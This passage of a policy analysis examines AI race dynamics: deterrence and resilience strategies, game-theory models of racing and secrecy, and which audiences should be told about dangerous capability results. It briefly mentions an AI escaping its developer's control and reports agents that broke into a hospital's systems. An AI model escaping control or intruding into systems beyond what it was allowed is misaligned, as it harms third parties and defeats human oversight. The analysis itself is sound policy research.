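| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation | Raises C | Hard to believe for small attacks, and useless if nobody can identify the attacker |
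| Reassure and reward | Share technology, open projects to inspection | Lowers L | Promises can be broken, and sharing strengthens the rival |

The strategies can conflict. A country cannot protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival, and it will struggle to seem friendly after disabling a rival's weapons in advance. Mueller favours measures with few such side effects, such as spare capacity and better tracing of covert attacks. Tracing matters most for the attacks in the first two rows of the earlier table, which take few resources and are the most likely to benefit the attacker.

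*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a national strategy based on resilience. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond, and a country that can do this has less reason to strike first in a crisis. The strategy would make the American AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. In terms of the condition, hardier data centres lower a rival's q and better defences lower America's L, so both sides have less reason to attack.

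This conflicts directly with MAIM, under which countries would avoid hardening their projects in ways that look threatening. Suppose hardening cuts q from 0.8 to 0.5 while π stays at 0.6. The expected benefit of an attack falls from 48 to 30, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But if the rival sees the hardening as proof that something dangerous is inside, and π rises to 0.9, the benefit is 45 and the attack is worthwhile again. A rival that sees the protection being built may also decide to strike before it is finished. Spreading ordinary work over more sites would probably look less alarming than moving one secret project underground.

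Resilience seems the better starting point for the United States because it does not require outsiders to judge correctly when a rival's research has become intolerable. But it does little about an AI that escapes its developer's control, a danger MAIM handles better, at least in theory.

### What a published measurement does to π

A published measurement changes a rival's estimate of how close the developer is. The table shows by how much for the fairly easy test in the earlier example, which 95% of models above a threshold pass and 30% of those below it. It compares a calm rival, which starts with π at 20%, and a worried one, which starts at 60%. With q at 0.8, L at 100 and C at 30, either rival will attack if π is above 37.5%.

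| What the developer publishes | Calm rival's π | Does it attack? | Worried rival's π | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | No | 60% | Yes |
| "Cannot rule out" | 44% | Yes | 83% | Yes |
| The model failed the test | 2% | No | 10% | No |

The calm rival puts the chance of a "cannot rule out" announcement at 43%, so publication raises the chance that it attacks from zero to 43%. The worried rival would attack without publication. It puts the chance of the same announcement at 69%, so publication has a 31% chance of preventing its attack. Publication is therefore risky when rivals are calm but helpful when they are already worried.

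Better tests reduce the risk. If only 5% of models below the threshold passed, a calm rival would see the announcement 23% of the time instead of 43%. The warning would be correct about five times in six instead of less than half the time. Fewer false alarms would also make an attack on a harmless project less likely.

The figures overstate the danger of publication in peacetime, because few open attacks on a nuclear-armed country would cost as little as 30. Warnings are more likely to lead a government to hacking or covert sabotage. The effect also depends on what the rival already knew. If Delaney is right that American companies can't keep China's spies out, Beijing may learn little new from an announcement.

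The example assumes that the rival believes what it reads. A government would probably take a company's admission of danger more seriously than its assurance that a model is harmless, since the company has obvious reasons to give the assurance. In that case, publication alarms a calm rival as much as in the example but reassures a worried one much less. Some governments may also discount the admission as advertising.

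The capability a developer announces may not be the one a rival fears. There is no public evidence that any government tried to sabotage Anthropic after its announcement about Mythos Preview, or OpenAI after its warning about Astra. If a model that can hack already exists, a rival has reason to fix its own software or steal the model. Evidence that a developer was close to automating its own research would be much more provocative, because a rival could still hope to prevent that by attacking.

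## Does revealing how close a developer is speed up a race, and who should be told?

When a developer publishes how close it is to a dangerous capability, a competitor that learns it is a few weeks behind may shorten its testing to catch up, while one that learns it is a year behind may see no point in hurrying. Economists and political scientists have modelled both reactions and reach different conclusions about openness, mainly because they make different assumptions about what rivals can see and whether those rivals can respond.

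### Knowing where a rival stands

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

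Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the other team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard will therefore cut corners and overtake unless the leader keeps its safety at or below

s = Δ / e

A leader with a small lead has to take large risks to keep it. If teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team expects to win even if it is careful, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

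Close races are more common than races between weak teams. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the winner's safety falls below one half in 44% of races when capabilities are public and in 25% when they are private. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for this case and for one where rivalry is milder and skill counts for less.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
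| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Even in this model, publishing everyone's position can be the safer choice when the teams dislike each other less.

The zeros in the first row are not a reason to avoid testing. Teams in the model know exactly how safe they are being, whereas a real developer needs tests to find out which precautions it lacks. OpenAI, for example, tightened the security around Astra because of its test results. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so it can't see a rival slow down and slow down in response.

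Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k − rival's k)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and 95% if m is 6. In the case they plot, which has high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners buys too little to be worth the risk, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

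This suggests treating capabilities differently. A small lead in hacking does not seem very decisive, since OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview's gains within the same month and open-weight models follow within months. A small lead in automated AI research might be decisive if it let the leader pull steadily further ahead. On this reasoning, publishing how well a model hacks is safer than publishing how close a company is to automating its own research.

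Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. The United States had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four, and more than a thousand by 1965. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, but it also set off a race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

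Both cases ended in a race, and the Cold War would probably have produced some race either way, so they are weak evidence about whether secrecy or openness is safer. The missile case does support the idea that a claim nobody can check may frighten a rival into racing without convincing it that racing is hopeless. Companies that advertise their models as alarmingly powerful should worry about this.

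### A dilemma or a problem of coordination

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries could cooperate at all. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x, against one that accelerates.

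Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it pays when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, like Root's first game. If the left side is smaller than c, it becomes a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives one country's payoff for a small and a large catastrophe cost.

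| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful, the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, a country does better to accelerate whether its rival accelerates or is careful. When c is 40, it does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but should still accelerate if its rival does. If a country thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is q, it gains from being careful only when q × c is more than 24. At c = 40, it must be more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful.

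Disclosure can help in two ways. Test results that reveal a serious danger raise c, and evidence that a rival has slowed down raises q. Neither is enough alone, because no amount of trust prevents a race in the first column, and two countries that both fear a catastrophe may still race because each expects the other to.

Being close to AGI matters too. In a version with many rounds, AGI arrives in each round with probability a, and until then the countries earn interim returns from their AI work. C is the return when both are careful, and F is the return to a country that accelerates while its rival is careful. If each country commits to one pace, the careful pace is stable when

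a / (1 − a) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

The next table keeps the same A, B and x.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | c = 10, careful work earns 2 more | c = 40, hurrying earns 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The careful pace is stable | The careful pace breaks down |
| 20% | The careful pace breaks down | The careful pace is stable |

News that AGI is near therefore pushes countries to race if they already think the prize outweighs the danger, and to hold back if they already think the danger is greater. An announcement that a company is close to AGI would be safer if it came with evidence of what could go wrong.

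The numbers are invented, and the model makes the strong assumptions that both countries have the same information, agree about the risks and control their companies. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may assess the danger differently. If Washington thinks c is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing accelerates, and Washington, knowing this, does too.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

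In some of the models above, rivals learn how capable the others are but cannot react as the race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

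Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and pacing, which means keeping roughly level with safety research, is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can happen. Suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both paced, and that the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing together then pays better than racing together only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 10% a year. This threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier.

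Hidden models make it harder for firms to hold capabilities work to the pace of safety research. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a rival cannot see a firm's progress until the firm releases a model six months later. A firm that secretly races while its rival stays at the pace of safety research gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. If the rival found out within two weeks, the lead would be about one week. This version of the race model also assumes that capabilities create no risk until release, an assumption the Hugging Face break-in has shown to be wrong.

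Earlier in the year, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop but not restart. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first achieves little, and both may race until a disaster happens. If firms notice quickly enough, both always stop eventually.

When each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse at middling levels of trust. Each firm then loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops, so each would rather go second. Stopping first makes sense only once detection is faster still. A modest increase in transparency between companies that half trust each other could therefore backfire, although this result comes from a stylised game and nobody has measured where real companies fall on trust or speed of detection.

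People seem to respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players competed in a simplified race, and the best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. This finding is only suggestive because it comes from exploratory analysis of a game, but it fits the idea that both restraint and recklessness spread when rivals can see them.

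These results are compatible. Learning a rival's exact position can make a close race worse, but knowing whether the rival has slowed down is useful to anyone willing to do the same, provided the news arrives quickly.

### Is the danger ambiguity or speed?

Two chapters in the volume by Kreps and colleagues address the policy dispute more directly. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but not how close the others are. States tend to assume the worst about what they cannot see. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and clashed repeatedly over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

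Her remedy is to develop AI quickly while letting others watch. Governments would follow published test results, how much computing developers use and what developers disclose about their models, without needing to inspect laboratories or publish code. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade. She concedes that an open state may lose out to a secretive one, and that China might prefer secrecy.

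Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. Competing companies cut corners, and he offers evidence that they were already doing so in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a model before release, when two years earlier they had sometimes had months. If AI improves as fast as he expects, governments will also have little time to learn how to avoid accidental wars, as they eventually learned to do with nuclear weapons.

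Brundage also favours openness, and wants common safety standards, ways to check compliance and advance notice of major releases. He and Kreps disagree about whether anyone can have both speed and openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. If so, Kreps's combination of speed and openness is unlikely to last, because companies will have to hide more as they go faster.

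Evidence would favour Kreps if governments with better information about a rival took fewer hostile steps, and if rumours caused more alarm than measurements did. The Manhattan Project supports her to some extent, since it was driven by fear of a German bomb that was never built. Evidence would favour Brundage if testing periods shrank and accidents became more common as rivals drew level, even when they could see each other's progress. Researchers could settle part of this from the companies' records by comparing, for each release, the days allowed for outside testing with the gap to the nearest rival at the time.

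The Cuban missile crisis weakens Kreps's case for going faster to shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. In 1961 the United States learned that it had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so Washington's uncertainty about the missile balance had shrunk before the most dangerous confrontation of the period, in 1962. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which seems too slow after the gains of 2026. If AGI is only a few years off, going faster would remove little ambiguity and leave less time for precautions. Brundage has the better case on speed, though his evidence of corner-cutting does not prove that competition caused all of it. He acknowledges that some testing became quicker because companies got better at it.

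### What followed the announcements of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar leap in hacking tests later that month. Companies take months to build a leading model, so OpenAI must have had most of GPT-5.5 before April, and the announcement affected at most when OpenAI released it.

Releases are also so frequent that one will often follow an announcement by chance. If four leading companies each released an important model every three months on average, at random times, the chance that at least one of the other three would do so in the month after any given announcement would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The same caution applies to the autumn releases. Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by November, about two months after OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI had a stronger successor by 1 December. Rivalry may have hurried either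 company, but both had reasons to keep releasing models anyway. Better evidence that such news speeds up a race would be a company bringing a release date forward or dropping a test after hearing it from a rival.

The pauses have a similar problem. OpenAI announced its two-week halt to some training soon after its warning about Astra, but attributed the halt to the Hugging Face break-in. The warning did lead OpenAI to restrict its own internal work, which is the clearest effect so far of measuring a dangerous capability.

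The public argument for a coordinated slowdown began before either announcement. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, the industry coordinate its pace, and governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

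Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This request is more modest than a pause and probably more useful, since a slowdown that nobody can verify would not last. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

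OpenAI had designated Astra as critical less than two weeks before the essay, which may have made the proposal more urgent. The break-in in July probably did too, but Amodei already held much the same view in January. These causes can't be separated by timing alone.

It is also unclear whether anyone slowed down. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers the period up to October, but it is too rough to show whether the pace changed in the last few weeks. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a model of racing to the accord. It divides the incentive to race into impatience,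 harm that a company ignores because it falls on others, and the contest for a prize. Auditors might make a company take more account of the harm, but they do little about the contest for the prize.

### Four audiences

The public, the developer's own government, independent evaluators and rival governments can each do different things with a measurement, so there is no reason to tell them all the same thing.

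| Audience | What it gains | How telling it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Can hold companies to their promises; software owners get time to make repairs | Every rival learns its position, and thieves learn which model is worth stealing |
| The developer's own government | Time to prepare defences and close gaps in the rules | Officials may push for a faster race or want the capability for themselves; their files can leak |
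| Independent evaluators | Enough detail to check what a company claims | More people have access to secrets, and may carry news between rivals |
| Rival governments | Early word of accidents, and evidence of restraint | A rival that was not worried may become so, and may try theft, sabotage or attack |

The public version should contain the least detail, because every other audience can read it too. Most people have no use for a time horizon or the size of a company's lead, and those figures are the most likely to set off a close race. The public does need to know that a dangerous capability exists and what the company has done about it. People who maintain software need more detail, early and in private, as the partners in Project Glasswing got.

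**The developer's own government.** California requires quarterly summaries that cover internal use, the period when outsiders know least about a model. A result can change sharply between summaries, as Astra's did, so a regulator also needs prompt reports. New York's coming 72-hour deadline applies to safety incidents, so it would not cover a high test score.

A government that learns its companies are ahead may decide to press the advantage. In the RAND model, this raises A − B, which turns a coordination problem back into a dilemma. Companies also have reason to fear how the government will respond to what they disclose. After the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models in June, a developer may well hesitate to volunteer bad news. A legal duty to report helps, because companies can then no longer avoid trouble by staying quiet. A state office that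 collects these reports from every leading company would be a major target for spies, who would learn which company to steal from. It should hold conclusions rather than technical details.

Independent evaluators can work inside a company with access to its records, as METR did at Anthropic. Outsiders learned from METR's study roughly how fast the company was moving, but not its methods.

Embedded evaluators are also in the best position to confirm a slowdown. They can detect a secret training run from computing records within days or weeks, long before the model is released. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this shortens the delay that makes cheating attractive. Confirmation works only if the evaluators may report what they find. METR's agreement with OpenAI for testing GPT-5.6 Sol let the company block conclusions drawn from non-public information, so a rival could not rely on an assurance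 given under those terms. An evaluator that works inside several companies will also learn who is ahead, so it should use separate teams and publish its findings on the same schedule for each company.

**Rival governments.** After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to an AI dialogue. The American announcement included a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Incidents are a sensible place to start, because both governments benefit from knowing that an attack was an accident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July, an early message might have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. But the United States could not have sent one immediately, because OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

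Sending test scores through the channel would be riskier. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to use a risky technology, suggests that a laggard holds back until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A very hostile government might therefore take more risks if it learned that it was far behind. As the earlier example of a published test result showed, the same announcement can make a calm government more likely to attack and a worried one less likely. It would be more useful to tell a rival about conduct, such as a halt to a large training run, and to let someone the rival trusts confirm it. Advance notice of a major release, which Brundage proposes, would also prevent surprises with little downside,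 since the public is about to find out anyway.

A government could offer something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. For AI, the leader might share methods for keeping models under control, or fixes for software that both countries use. This exchange would be harder to arrange for general-purpose models, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

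### Reporting that a level was crossed, without saying how

A developer could report that its model has crossed a threshold while withholding the training method, the testers' tools and the margin by which it crossed. This protects the information most useful to a thief or a competitor, but it still reveals that the capability is possible, which alone can encourage others to pursue it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states have a reason to hide even a demonstration that something works, because revealing it may increase competition.

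Delaying public disclosure can reduce this problem. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, almost four weeks before it was sure. It could instead have told the government and an evaluator at once and waited to tell the public until its safeguards were ready. During such a delay the public must trust people it cannot see, so the law should limit the delay, perhaps to a month or two. Developers should immediately tell the public about any incident that harms outsiders.

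Silence also conveys information. Suppose rivals think there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed a threshold. If the company would always report a crossing, its silence lowers their estimate to zero. If it would report a crossing only half the time, silence still leaves the estimate at about 11%, so rivals remain suspicious even of a company that has nothing to report. A reporting rule that applies to every company is therefore more reassuring than voluntary announcements.

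The timing of a report can also reveal a developer's progress. Anthropic's 30-day analyses of internally used models are due only when the risks have grown significantly, so the appearance of one signals that they have. If every company files on fixed dates, the act of filing reveals nothing. Urgent reports could go privately to the government and the evaluators. The next regular public report could then state which thresholds each company had crossed and whether an outside evaluator agreed, without giving the number of weeks between companies.
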